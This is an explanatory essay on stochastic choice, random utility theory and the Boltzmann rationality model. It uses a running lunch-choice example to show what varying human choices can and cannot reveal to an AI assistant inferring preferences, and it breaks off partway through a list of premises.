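# What the randomness of human choices reveals about values, and when it misleads AI assistants

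## Why choices vary, and how an assistant reads the variation

Stochastic choice means that the same person or group picks different options from the same menu on different occasions. Psychologists first observed it in experiments where people judged which of two lines was longer or which of two lights was brighter. Economists have documented it in choices between gambles since the early 1950s. It now matters in practice because some AI systems learn what people want from their choices. Such a system needs a rule for estimating what a person values when those choices vary. The usual rule assumes that the more the choices vary, the closer the options are in value, which is sometimes correct.

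Suppose an assistant has to plan one person's lunches for the coming month. On each of ten earlier days, the canteen offered soup and salad, and the person chose soup seven times and salad three times.

The menu is the set of options available on one occasion, here soup and salad. A choice probability is the chance that the person takes a particular option from a given menu. Economists describe these probabilities with a stochastic choice function P, which assigns a number P(x, S) between 0 and 1 to every option x and menu S. The numbers for one menu add up to 1, and any option not on the menu gets 0. Ten lunches give a rough estimate of one such number, P(soup, {soup, salad}) ≈ 0.7, but no evidence about what the person would choose if a sandwich were added to the menu. An option's utility is a number for how good it is for the chooser.

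A choice frequency of 0.7 can mean different things. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, distinguish an empirical reading of P(x, S), the share of occasions on which the person chose x, from a theoretical reading, the actual probability of that choice. Even an actual probability need not come from randomness in the person. Someone who takes soup whenever the morning is cold follows a fixed rule, but their choices look random to an assistant that doesn't know the temperature.

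The count would be the same if ten colleagues had eaten once each and seven had taken soup. The lunch record describes one person over time, whereas a single choice from each member of a group cannot show how each member tends to choose. Suppose 70% of a large group take soup. Everyone might take soup with probability 0.7, or 70% might always take soup and 30% always take salad. If everyone is offered the same menu again, 42% will switch in the first case (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) and nobody will in the second. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) sets out the general case, in which two periods are enough to test whether people are fixed types, provided that each person's probabilities stay the same, one choice does not alter the next, and the draws are otherwise independent.

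In *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023), 142 people faced the same 91 pairs of lotteries twice. The share choosing each lottery stayed stable, but the average person reversed slightly more than 29% of their choices.

### How often people change their answers

Other experiments with gambles find somewhat fewer reversals. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, analysed data from 155 people who made the same 47 choices four times in one session. When a person's answers to the same question were compared in pairs, 80.7% of the pairs matched. In a second experiment, 28 people made a different set of choices twelve times, over three days within a week, and 76.0% of the pairs matched. In the first experiment, answers matched more often when the expected values of the two gambles were further apart.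 In both experiments, answers matched less often when more time had passed between them.

Nearly everyone changes some answers when questions are repeated, but mostly on a minority of the questions. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) showed 103 students 37 pairs of lotteries four times each. All but three students switched at least once, but in 81% of student-pair combinations all four answers agreed. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked 80 students ten questions three times each, with other questions in between, and 90% changed at least one answer. Almost all the changes came on four hard questions where neither lottery was an obvious winner. Between 39% and 51% of students switched on each of those, compared with at most 6% on any other question. Economists disagree about whether people switch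 because of noise when the options are similar in value or because they mix their choices on purpose.

By these standards the lunch record is a wobbly one. Pick two of the ten days at random and the lunches match in 24 of the 45 possible pairs, or 53%. That may be less odd for food than for gambles. Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024), in *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, reanalysed data from 30 people who had first stated what they would pay for each of 60 snacks and then chose between pairs of them. They took the snack they had priced higher in only 64% of trials. (This compares choices with stated prices, not with earlier choices, so it is a looser test than a straight repetition.)

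Outside the choice laboratory the picture is similar:

- In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 people answered the same questions two weeks apart. They gave the same answer to 80% of items from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, and made the same choice in 53% of economic games.
- In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), only 5 of 52 participants in one of the studies answered every repeated moral scenario the same way each time, and controversial scenarios produced more switching than uncontroversial ones.
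- *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) draws on 3,712 American households in which the same person stated a willingness to take financial risks in 2007 and again in 2009. On a four-level scale, 41% chose a different level the second time.

A financial crisis happened between those last two interviews, so part of the 41% probably reflects people changing their minds for good reason. The reversal rate alone doesn't distinguish those changes from carelessness.

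### From choices to reward

Reward inference means estimating what a person wants from what they do, using a model that links the two. The term "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act to raise a numerical score. Here the score to infer is the person's own utility, so r(soup) is how good soup is for this person. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that evidence about reward can come from picking one of two options, demonstrating a task, pushing a robot's arm away or switching the robot off. In each case the person has chosen from a set of options. The observer often has to guess that set, and guessing wrong can lead to a mistaken estimate of what the person wants.

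The assistance game is a formal account of why a helper needs to infer what a person wants. Two players, a human and an assistant, receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. Researchers proposed the framework in the mid-2010s. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version. In each round, the human observes the current preference, θ, and acts. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive a reward that depends on the two actions and on θ. Since the assistant has no competing goal, it fails the person only through ignorance or poor coordination, and its success depends heavily on how it interprets the person's actions.

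θ may differ from round to round in this version. So seven soups and three salads need not involve any noise: the person may have wanted soup on seven days and salad on three, and acted accordingly every time.

Most reward inference takes another route and assumes a fixed reward plus imperfect choosing. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes Boltzmann rationality as the most common model of human feedback in the field. Under this assumption a person picks option x from menu S with probability

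$$P(x, S) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(x))}{\sum_{y \in S} \exp(\beta\, r(y))}$$

where β, the rationality coefficient, sets how reliably better options win. At β = 0 the person picks uniformly at random, and as β goes to infinity the person never errs. With two options the formula goes by the name Bradley–Terry. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), developers use this form when they fine-tune large language models, including ChatGPT, on human feedback.

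To run the lunches through it, divide the probability of soup by the probability of salad. The denominators cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\beta\,[r(\text{soup}) - r(\text{salad})] = \ln\frac{P(\text{soup})}{P(\text{salad})} = \ln\frac{7}{3} \approx 0.85$$

The 0.85 is β multiplied by how much better soup is, and the two can't be separated using the record alone. Soup is better by 0.85 units if β = 1, but by only 0.085 if β = 10. A sloppy chooser who much prefers soup would therefore have the same record of ten lunches as a careful chooser who slightly prefers it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that the standard practice is to hold β fixed, and proposes letting it vary with how reliable each answer is likely to be.

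Some allowance for error is hard to avoid. If the person never erred, each choice would strictly constrain the reward. The soup days would require r(soup) ≥ r(salad) and the salad days r(salad) ≥ r(soup), so the two dishes would have to be exactly equal. Someone who chose soup ninety-nine times and salad once would also have to value them equally, which is absurd.

Jeon and colleagues treat the inference as Bayesian updating, in which the system starts with a belief about the reward and revises it after every choice. Suppose β = 1 and the assistant considers only two hypotheses, that soup is better by 0.85 or that salad is better by 0.85, and starts with even odds. Each soup day multiplies the odds in favour of soup by 7/3, and each salad day divides them by 7/3. After seven soup days and three salad days, the odds in favour of soup are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1.

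That sounds decisive only because the assistant never considered a tie. This sequence of lunches would be just 2.3 times more probable if the true chance of soup were 0.7 than if the person were in effect tossing a coin.

### What ten lunches can show

Someone who chooses soup over salad on seven of ten days may have no preference, since a fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten tosses about 17% of the time. The exact 95% interval for the person's true frequency of choosing soup is roughly 0.35 to 0.93. At 0.35, seven or more soups in ten would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and at 0.93, seven or fewer would be about as rare. Under the Boltzmann formula, β times the utility difference could therefore lie anywhere from about −0.63, a mild preference for salad, to 2.64, a strong preference for soup. An assistant that stores only the point estimate of 0.85 loses this uncertainty. It should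 estimate how much the person's choices vary before trying to explain why, and ten days are too few to do that precisely. With 70 soups in 100 days, the interval would shrink to about 0.60 to 0.79.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes independent draws with a fixed probability, and people's choices tend not to behave like that. Zylberberg and colleagues report that when a pair was repeated in the snack experiment, participants were more likely to choose the same item if the two presentations came close together. Spicer and colleagues found the same pattern with gambles. If lunches close together also tend to match, ten of them carry less information than ten coin tosses, and the interval should be wider still. The count also leaves out the order of the choices, so it can't distinguish three salads scattered over two weeks, which look like wavering, from three on the last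 three days, which could be the start of a new habit.

### The same ten lunches under different causes

Even if the assistant knew that the true frequency was 0.7, the Boltzmann formula would return 0.85 regardless of what produced that frequency, and there are many possible causes. Ok and Tserenjigmid analyse indifference, indecisiveness and experimentation, and also mention fluctuating tastes, mistakes, wandering attention and deliberate randomness. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, sort the explanations into changing preferences, mistakes around a stable preference, and a wish to randomize, and they think all three occur.

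For tomorrow's lunch alone, soup is a sensible guess under most of them. Over a month the right help differs:

- Soup may be somewhat better for the person, with noise in the comparison sometimes tipping the choice to salad, and then the assistant should order soup every day.
- The two dishes may be exactly as good as each other, so that the assistant can order whichever is cheaper or quicker.
- The person's taste may shift with the weather or with mood, which makes it worth finding out what today is like before ordering.
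- The person may be unable to rank the dishes without holding them equal, say because one is healthier and the other more comforting, and here the assistant does better to lay out the trade-off than to settle it.
- The salads may have been experiments by someone who mostly likes soup, in which case the assistant should leave room for trying things and not count the trials as votes for salad.
- A confusing menu may have led the person to misjudge what was in each dish, and a clearer description would help more than any forecast.
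- The person may have pressed the wrong button three times, which calls for soup every day and a confirmation step.
- The soup may have run out, or escaped the person's notice, on the three salad days, so that the person chose soup every time it was really an option.
- Two people with steady and opposite tastes may share the account, and the assistant needs to know who is eating.
- The person may want variety and be aiming for a mixture, so that thirty soups in a row would be a mistake even though soup is the favourite.

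## Random utility theory: what choice frequencies can and cannot identify

Two of the explanations for the ten lunches have the same form. If the person's taste shifts with the weather, or if two people with opposite tastes share the account, then every choice in the record was the best one by the ranking that applied that day. A random utility model describes choices of this kind. It is a probability distribution μ over strict rankings of the options. On each occasion one ranking applies, with the probability that μ gives it, and the chooser takes whichever option on the menu stands highest in it. The probability of choosing x from menu S is therefore the total probability of the rankings that put x above everything else in S:

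$$P(x, S) = \sum_{\succ} \mu(\succ)\,\mathbf{1}[\,x \succ y \text{ for every other } y \in S\,]$$

The name comes from a version of the theory that gives each option x a numerical utility, v(x) + ε(x), where v is fixed and ε varies between occasions. The chooser takes the option with the highest total. Im (2024), in slides on Tomasz Strzalecki's book *Stochastic Choice Theory*, notes that with finitely many options the two versions allow the same choice probabilities. The Boltzmann rule is the special case in which the ε's are independent draws from one particular distribution.

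The basic idea comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that each of two stimuli makes an impression whose strength varies from moment to moment, and that people report whichever is stronger at the time. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, allowed any distribution over rankings and found a set of inequalities that the choice probabilities must still satisfy. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) credits the converse to Jean-Claude Falmagne, who proved in 1978 that any choice probabilities satisfying those inequalities fit some random utility model.

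### What a random utility model rules out

The simplest restriction is regularity, meaning that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an option that was already there. In symbols, if x is in S and S is a subset of T, then P(x, T) ≤ P(x, S). This holds because any ranking that puts soup first on a menu still puts it first when other dishes are removed.

Suppose the canteen starts selling sandwiches, and the assistant somehow knows the person's exact choice probabilities on every menu:

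| Menu | Soup | Salad | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, salad | 0.70 | 0.30 | – |
| Soup, sandwich | 0.65 | – | 0.35 |
| Salad, sandwich | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Every number in the bottom row is smaller than the numbers above it, so regularity holds. The size of each drop is also the probability of a ranking. When soup is added to salad and sandwich, salad's share falls by 0.30, from 0.50 to 0.20. The person switches from salad to soup on days when they rank soup first, salad second and sandwich third, so the ranking soup–salad–sandwich has probability 0.30. The same subtraction gives 0.20 for soup–sandwich–salad, 0.20 for sandwich–soup–salad, 0.15 for salad–soup–sandwich, 0.10 for sandwich–salad–soup and 0.05 for salad–sandwich–soup.

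The six differences always add up to 1, because the three pairs contribute 3 and the subtractions remove 2. So if none of them is negative, they are the probabilities of the six rankings. With three options, regularity is therefore the only condition the data must meet to fit a random utility model.

With four options it isn't enough. Imagine that the person takes soup over salad with probability 0.7, that soup's share drops to 0.6 when a sandwich joins the menu, that it also drops to 0.6 when a stew joins instead, and that it drops to 0.4 when both join. Soup loses ground every time, as regularity requires. But the sandwich alone takes soup's place on only 10% of days, and so does the stew, so together they can take at most 20% and soup should keep at least 0.5. Block and Marschak's inequalities catch this. For every menu S and every option x in it, they require

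$$q(x, S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} (-1)^{|T \setminus S|}\, P(x, T) \ge 0$$

where T runs over S and all the larger menus that contain it. In a random utility model, q(x, S) is the probability that the person ranks everything outside S above x, and x above the rest of S. For soup and the menu {soup, salad}, the example gives 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.4 = −0.1, and probabilities can't be negative. In the three-option table, q(soup, {soup}) is 1 − 0.70 − 0.65 + 0.50 = 0.15. That is the probability that soup comes last, and it matches the 0.10 and 0.05 found above.

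*Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) counts one inequality for each pairing of an option with a menu containing it, or n·2^(n−1) for n options. That makes 12 for three options and 5,120 for ten. Checking them all requires choice probabilities from every menu, and no one's lunch record will include all of those.

Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter, in work that began in 1971, found a condition that also applies when the observer has seen only some menus. For any list of choices from observed menus, the probabilities can't add up to more than the largest number of choices on the list that a single ranking would produce. For example, no ranking puts soup over salad, salad over sandwich, and sandwich over soup, so the probabilities of those three choices can add up to at most 2. Someone who makes each choice 70% of the time fails the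 condition, with a total of 2.1, while someone who makes each 60% of the time passes. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) notes that these "triangle inequalities" are all that random utility implies when the data consist of pairwise choices among three options.

Observed choice frequencies are estimates, so they can violate an inequality by chance. Kitamura and Stoye (2018) published a statistical test that allows for this, and Turansick (2025) proposes another in *An alternative approach for nonparametric analysis of random utility models*. Neither test is needed for the original lunch record, because it contains a single menu of two options, and a random utility model can produce any choice frequency there.

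### Decoys

A decoy is an option clearly worse than one of the others, its target, but not clearly worse than the rest. Suppose the canteen adds a smaller salad at the same price as the ordinary one. Nobody buys it, but the ordinary salad's share rises from 0.3 to 0.4. By the subtraction used above, the ranking small salad–salad–soup would have probability 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Probabilities can't be negative, so no distribution over rankings can produce these shares. A genuine rise of this kind therefore refutes every random utility model, including the Boltzmann rule with any rewards and any β.

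Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported such rises in 1982. They asked people to make hypothetical choices among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, films and television sets. According to Im's summary, a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2%. In 1989, Itamar Simonson found that an option's share rose by 17.5% when a new, more extreme option made it the compromise. Those choices were also largely hypothetical, but shoppers spending real money have violated regularity too. In a study that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000, 30% of shoppers who visited a tasting booth with 6 varieties of jam bought some, compared with 3% when the booth had 24. Shoppers could buy nothing in either case, and the share who did so was 70% with the smaller selection and 97% with the larger one.

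All of these comparisons assume that the people who faced the longer menu had the same mix of tastes as those who faced the shorter one. An experimenter can ensure this by assigning menus at random, but a delivery app usually doesn't assign them that way. Wang (2026), in *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus*, describes a city where half the users prefer sushi and half prefer pizza, and where an expensive new sushi restaurant that no one orders from joins the platform. The recommender shows the new restaurant to 90% of the sushi lovers and 10% of the pizza lovers. Among users who don't see it, 10% order from the old sushi restaurant. Among users who do, 90% order from it. Every user follows a fixed ranking, and the old restaurant would get 50% of orders if everyone saw the same menu, but the difference between the two groups looks like a very large decoy effect.

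Wang proves that any choice data can arise in this way from people with fixed rankings. An assistant that trims the canteen menu to suit the person's mood creates the same problem. If it shows the small salad mainly on days when it expects the person to want salad, offering the small salad will seem to make the person more likely to choose the large one. To learn whether it does, the assistant has to show some menus at random. *Random Utility with Aggregation* (Liao, Saito and Sandroni, 2026) shows that regularity can also fail without any decoy effect when one entry is a catch-all, such as "something else", whose hidden contents change with the menu.

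If those explanations are ruled out, a decoy effect means that how the person compares two dishes depends on what else is on the menu. More data of the same kind won't fix the model. The assistant can still predict choices from a menu it has seen before, but it can't combine choices from different menus as though they came from one stable set of rankings.

### Which tastes go together

Data that pass every test may still fit more than one distribution. Three options leave no room for this, since the subtractions give each ranking its probability. Four options do, and Peter Fishburn gave the standard example in 1998. Let a be soup, b salad, c stew and d sandwich, and consider two people:

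- Ana has the ranking abcd on half of all days and badc on the other half.
- Ben has the ranking abdc on half of all days and bacd on the other half.

Ana and Ben both always prefer soup and salad to stew and sandwich. If the menu has both soup and salad, each person picks soup half the time and salad half the time. If it has only one of the two, each person picks that one. If it has neither, but has both stew and sandwich, each person picks stew half the time and sandwich half the time. They therefore have identical choice probabilities on all 15 possible menus, although they never share a ranking.

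The difference would matter to anyone ordering lunch for them. Ana likes soup best and prefers stew to a sandwich on her hot-food days, and she likes salad best and prefers a sandwich to stew on her cold-food days. Ben prefers a sandwich to stew on the days he likes soup best. Suppose one of them asks for soup, and the canteen has run out of both soup and salad. The assistant should order stew for Ana and a sandwich for Ben, but it couldn't learn this even from a perfect record of how often each of them chose each dish from every menu.

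Turansick (2021) describes the general problem in *Identification in the Random Utility Model*. Choice frequencies show how often a person ranks w above x and how often they rank y above z, but not necessarily how often both are true at once, because two marginal distributions don't generally determine the joint distribution.

The width of the remaining range depends on the data. *Identification in Stochastic Choice* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2026) gives the example of a town where voters hold the same four rankings, this time of transport policies. The group with ranking abdc makes up three eighths of the population in one distribution that fits the polls, and anywhere from a quarter to five eighths in others that fit equally well. A politician therefore couldn't determine from vote shares whether that group was a majority, even with polls on every possible menu of policies.

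Caradonna and Turansick also show that this ambiguity always has the same source. It arises when two rankings agree on which options form the top group but order both the top and bottom groups differently. Exchanging their bottom groups produces two new rankings, so Ana's abcd and badc become Ben's abdc and bacd. Shifting equal amounts of probability from the first pair to the second leaves every choice frequency unchanged, and any two distributions with the same frequencies differ only by a finite series of such shifts. An analyst can therefore compute exact upper and lower bounds on the share of any ranking and see whether they are narrow enough for the decision at hand.

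### When the distribution is unique

Under Turansick's theorem, choice frequencies identify a unique distribution over rankings unless two rankings with positive probability split the options into the same top and bottom groups and order both groups differently. Both groups must have at least two options for this to happen, so the distribution is always unique with three options. With four or more, it is not unique under any model that gives every ranking a positive probability, such as the Boltzmann rule. A developer who fits the rule still gets a single answer for β times the reward differences, but the formula, rather than the data, determines which tastes go together.

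Other models make the distribution over rankings unique by limiting which rankings can occur together. The best known is the single-crossing model, published in 2017 by Jose Apesteguia, Miguel Ballester and Jay Lu. It starts from an ordering of the options that is given in advance, say from hottest to coldest. It must be possible to arrange the rankings in a sequence along which each pair of options switches places at most once, and always in favour of the hotter one. At most one distribution that meets this condition fits any data set.

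This solution depends on an ordering that the choice data don't supply. Turansick applies the model to Fishburn's example and finds that one ordering selects the first pair of rankings and another selects the second. From the same data, an assistant will conclude that it is dealing with Ana if it orders dishes by temperature, but with Ben if it orders them by price and soup and sandwich happen to be the cheaper dish in each pair. Single-crossing is a reasonable assumption when one dimension drives the choices, as with how much risk someone will accept, but lunch choices may not be driven by a single dimension.

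Caradonna and Turansick extend the approach with a condition they call swap progressivity. Any data that fit a random utility model have exactly one swap-progressive distribution, even if they have no single-crossing distribution. When a single-crossing distribution does exist, it is the same as the swap-progressive one. The result still depends on the ordering the analyst supplied.

Chambers and Turansick (2025), in *The limits of identification in discrete choice*, calculate how much an assumption of this type has to exclude. If an analyst guarantees uniqueness by listing in advance the rankings that people may have, the list can contain at most (n − 2)·2^(n−1) + 2 rankings for n options. That is 18 of the 24 possible rankings for four options, 50 of 120 for five, and 1,794 of 362,880 for nine. With nine options, the analyst must therefore rule out more than 99.5% of all rankings.

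Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that the frequencies of choices between lotteries identify a unique distribution of rankings if every ranking obeys expected utility, meaning that the person values a lottery by the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. Unlike dishes on an ordinary menu, two lotteries can differ in the chances of several prizes at once. Which one the person takes then depends on a weighted sum of the prizes' utilities, so the frequencies of many such choices reveal how those utilities vary together.

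People often violate expected utility, so it matters whether the result holds without it. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, finds that the result still holds in a model with one extra parameter for how much a person dislikes disappointing outcomes. In weighted expected utility, another well-known generalisation, the result holds with three prizes but fails with four or more. Lin doesn't have a general explanation of when the result holds, and calls finding one an important direction for future work.

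Another solution is to collect better data. Lin cites 2026 work by Dutta and colleagues that recovers the distribution from linked sequences of pairwise choices. In the canteen, we could ask the person on a soup day whether they would rather have stew or a sandwich if the soup ran out. One honest answer would be enough to tell Ana from Ben, which no number of separate lunch choices could do.

### No ranking is the true one

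If the assistant recovers the distribution of rankings exactly, it knows how often each one applies. But the theory doesn't identify any of them, even the most frequent, as the person's real preference.

A majority vote among the rankings may not produce an overall winner either. Give probability one third each to soup–salad–sandwich, salad–sandwich–soup and sandwich–soup–salad. Soup then beats salad, salad beats sandwich, and sandwich beats soup, each two thirds of the time. Choice frequencies identify this distribution uniquely, as they always do with three options, and Chambers and Turansick prove that the same holds for longer cycles if no rankings outside the cycle can occur. So an observer can know the full distribution and still have no overall winner. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, a 2023 paper that compares stochastic choice models by how rational they are, gives a related warning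 that a random utility model can rank below every other model unless its utility functions are suitably consistent with one another.

A more practical problem for an assistant is that choice frequencies cannot always distinguish changing preferences from inattention. One person might always like soup best, salad second and sandwiches least, but be so distracted on 60% of days that they pick from the menu at random. They would take soup over salad with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, as in the original record. Their choice frequencies on every menu would also match those of an attentive person who has the ranking soup–salad–sandwich with probability 0.5 and each of the other five rankings with probability 0.1. A random utility model fits both people perfectly.

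Ordering soup every day would be right for the distracted person, but it would give the attentive person the best of the three dishes on only 60% of days and the worst on 20%. Whether the assistant has served the person well therefore depends on whether the other five rankings were tastes or accidents. Passing all the Block–Marschak inequalities does not show which they were.

Some models assume that one ranking is the person's true preference. Turansick describes one such model, by Honda (2021), in which occasional cravings each move a single option to a different place in that ranking. An assistant could aim for the true ranking if it is willing to disregard cravings, such as one for salad. But one could just as reasonably assume that each day's ranking is what is good for the person that day.

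In random utility theory, a person's choice depends only on each option's total utility, v(x) + ε(x), where v is the steady part and ε is the random part. An analyst can therefore add 5 to v(salad) and subtract 5 from ε(salad) without changing any choice probability. To give v a definite value, the analyst has to assume something about ε, for example that it has the same distribution for every option. Treating v as the person's welfare requires a further assumption, that ε is noise and not part of what the person wants.

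## The Boltzmann rule and what it assumes

An assistant that uses the Boltzmann rule to interpret the lunch record assumes that r is what the person wants, that the rest is noise, and that this noise follows one exact formula. Researchers have arrived at the formula from four starting points, each with different reasons to believe it and different ways it could be wrong.

### Odds that stay fixed across menus

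In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce began with independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the property that the odds between two options do not change when other options are added or removed. Under IIA, if a person chooses soup over salad by 7 to 3 when those are the only dishes, the ratio must still be 7 to 3 when sandwiches are also available.

To turn this into a formula, pick any dish as a yardstick, say salad, and let v(x) be the odds of choosing x over salad. Under IIA those odds are the same on every menu, so the probabilities on any menu are proportional to the v's:

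$$P(x, S) = \frac{v(x)}{\sum_{y \in S} v(y)}$$

Nothing so far links v to reward. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020), a study of how robots should interpret human movement, presents the link as a further assumption, v(x) = exp(r(x)). *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives a reason for it. Suppose the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their rewards. The odds of soup against a sandwich equal the odds of soup against salad times the odds of salad against a sandwich, while the differences in reward add. An increasing function that turns sums into products must be exponential, so the odds are exp(βd) for a reward difference d and some positive β.

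Luce's derivation shows which data would refute the rule. For example, no Boltzmann rule can produce the choices in the invented canteen table, which a random utility model fitted exactly. Diners choose salad and sandwich equally often when those are the only dishes, but they choose three sandwiches for every two salads when soup is also on the menu.

IIA doesn't constrain choices between only two options, because there is no third option to add or remove. Pitis notes that any increasing function of the reward difference would then work as well as the exponential, and that pairwise comparisons are the typical way to collect human feedback on language models. Luce claimed less for the axiom than later users have. According to Decision Science News, he offered it as a deliberately simple theory that left out similarity, context effects and response times.

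### Independent noise on each option

In a random utility model whose steady part is the reward, an option's total utility is r(x) + ε(x), where ε(x) is random. The Boltzmann rule follows if the ε's are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use to model the largest of many random values.

One way to see why is to imagine an alarm clock for each dish. If ε(x) has a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/β, then exp(−β[r(x) + ε(x)]) behaves like the waiting time for an alarm that is equally likely to ring at any moment, at an average rate of exp(βr(x)) rings per hour. The dish with the highest utility is the one whose alarm rings first. The chance that soup's alarm rings first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the Boltzmann formula.

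In this derivation, β determines the size of the noise. TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives the variance of a Gumbel distribution, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. With β = 1, each dish's appeal therefore varies from day to day by more than the steady 0.85 gap between soup and salad, and the person chooses salad on three days in ten.

According to Pitis's summary, John Yellott proved in 1977 that if the noise is independent and identically distributed and there are at least three options, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) holds only for Gumbel noise. Normally distributed noise would give almost the same probabilities for soup and salad, but it would violate IIA if a sandwich were added.

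A person who always takes whatever seems best at the moment can look Boltzmann-rational. The weak point is the assumption that the noise in one option's value is independent of the noise in the others. *Random Utility*, a review of discrete choice models, gives the example of a traveller who puts a higher value on every form of public transport for a reason the analyst can't observe, so the noise raises the values of bus and train together. A cold morning likewise raises the values of both soup and stew.

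### The least committal guess

Jeon and colleagues suppose the observer knows that the person is a satisficer, Herbert Simon's word for someone who settles for a good enough option, and that the person's average reward falls short of the best available by δ. Many patterns of choice have the same average reward. To avoid assuming anything beyond that average, the observer picks the pattern with the greatest entropy, −Σ p ln p, which measures how spread out the probabilities are.

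To find it, maximise the entropy with a multiplier β on the reward constraint and a multiplier λ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For each option this gives

$$-\ln p(x) - 1 + \beta\, r(x) - \lambda = 0$$

so p(x) is proportional to exp(βr(x)). Each shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. As δ goes to zero, β goes to infinity. If δ equals the average loss from picking at random, β is zero. A person who does even worse than that has a negative β and, in the limit, always takes the worst option. In the canteen, three salads in ten days cost the person 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.25 a day, which matches β = 1. Tossing a coin would cost about 0.42.

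Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, which seems too strong. A satisficer in Simon's sense might take the first acceptable dish on the counter, in which case the order of the dishes determines the choice. The entropy step represents the observer's ignorance rather than this process. It gives us a decent reason to use the Boltzmann rule when we know only how well someone does on average, but not once we know anything about how they choose.

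### Paying for precision

In the fourth derivation the person chooses the probabilities. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study people who act as if they were solving

$$\max_{p} \sum_{x \in S} \left[\, r(x)\,p(x) - c(p(x)) \,\right]$$

where c is a convex cost. Concentrating on the best dish is expensive, so the person spreads the choices out. The cost c(p) = (1/β) p ln p gives the Boltzmann rule. The cost might reflect the effort of avoiding mistakes, or the person might want to randomize, for example to hedge against uncertainty about their own tastes. These are very different reasons for eating salad, but they lead to the same formula.

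Other costs lead to other formulas. Suppose one dish has utility 1 and the others have utility 0. With the cost −ln p, the odds of choosing the best dish over any one rival are 1.62 when there is one rival and 1.10 when there are ten. With the entropy cost and β = 1, the odds are 2.72 in both cases. A drop in the odds as dishes are added is plausible, since someone looking at eleven dishes may take less care over each comparison than someone looking at two.

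Fudenberg and colleagues prove that choices fit some cost function of this kind exactly when a rescaling of the probabilities would make the odds constant across menus. The proof assumes that every option has some chance of being picked and that the data include all menus of two and three options. The Boltzmann rule is the case that needs no rescaling, which makes it the only member of this large family that satisfies IIA. No member of the family can produce a decoy effect.

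### A theorem for designing agents

Pitis has the most complete derivation, and it concerns artificial agents. In reinforcement learning, many algorithms add an entropy bonus to the agent's reward, which pays the agent for keeping its choices spread out. This conflicts with expected utility theory, where a lottery is worth exactly the weighted average of its outcomes. Pitis removes the conflict by applying expected utility only to chance, meaning events that the environment imposes on the agent. For the agent's own choices he adopts two axioms, each with two parts:

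- IIA requires that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values. It also requires that the probability of an action depend only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
- Monotonicity requires that a better action be more likely, and that improving an action never make the menu worth less.

Given at least three actions and some standard conditions on preferences over time, an agent satisfies these axioms if and only if it follows the Boltzmann rule for some positive β and values a menu at

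$$V(S) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \sum_{x \in S} \exp(\beta\, r(x)) = \sum_{x \in S} p(x)\,r(x) + \frac{1}{\beta}H(p)$$

where H is the entropy. Set r(salad) = 0, r(soup) = 0.85 and β = 1. The menu is then worth 1.20, of which 0.59 is the average reward and 0.61 is the entropy bonus. Without salad it would be worth 0.85, a loss of about 0.36, and 1 − exp(−0.36) gives back salad's share of 0.3. In problems with several steps, the agent values an action at its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the menus it leads to, with the bonus included.

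Pitis contrasts Luce's aim, modelling human choice, with using the axioms to constrain what an agent should do. A developer can build IIA into an agent, so that actions can be added or removed without recalibrating the others, but can't build it into people. The theorem is no evidence that people choose this way, so citing it to support a model of human feedback would be a mistake. Even as a design rule, it relies on the value half of IIA, which Pitis calls a strong assumption. Pitis adds that the axioms don't explain why having a choice is valuable.

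### Six premises

An assistant that applies the rule to real choices relies on six premises beyond the formula, and the lunch record by itself supports none of them.

To infer values with the Boltzmann rule, an observer must know everything the person could have chosen. The formula's denominator sums over all these options, and Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe the need for complete information about them as a limitation. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone who takes a taxi across a city because it never occurs to them to borrow a friend's bicycle, which would be quicker. An observer who counts the bicycle as an option may conclude that the person likes sitting in taxis.

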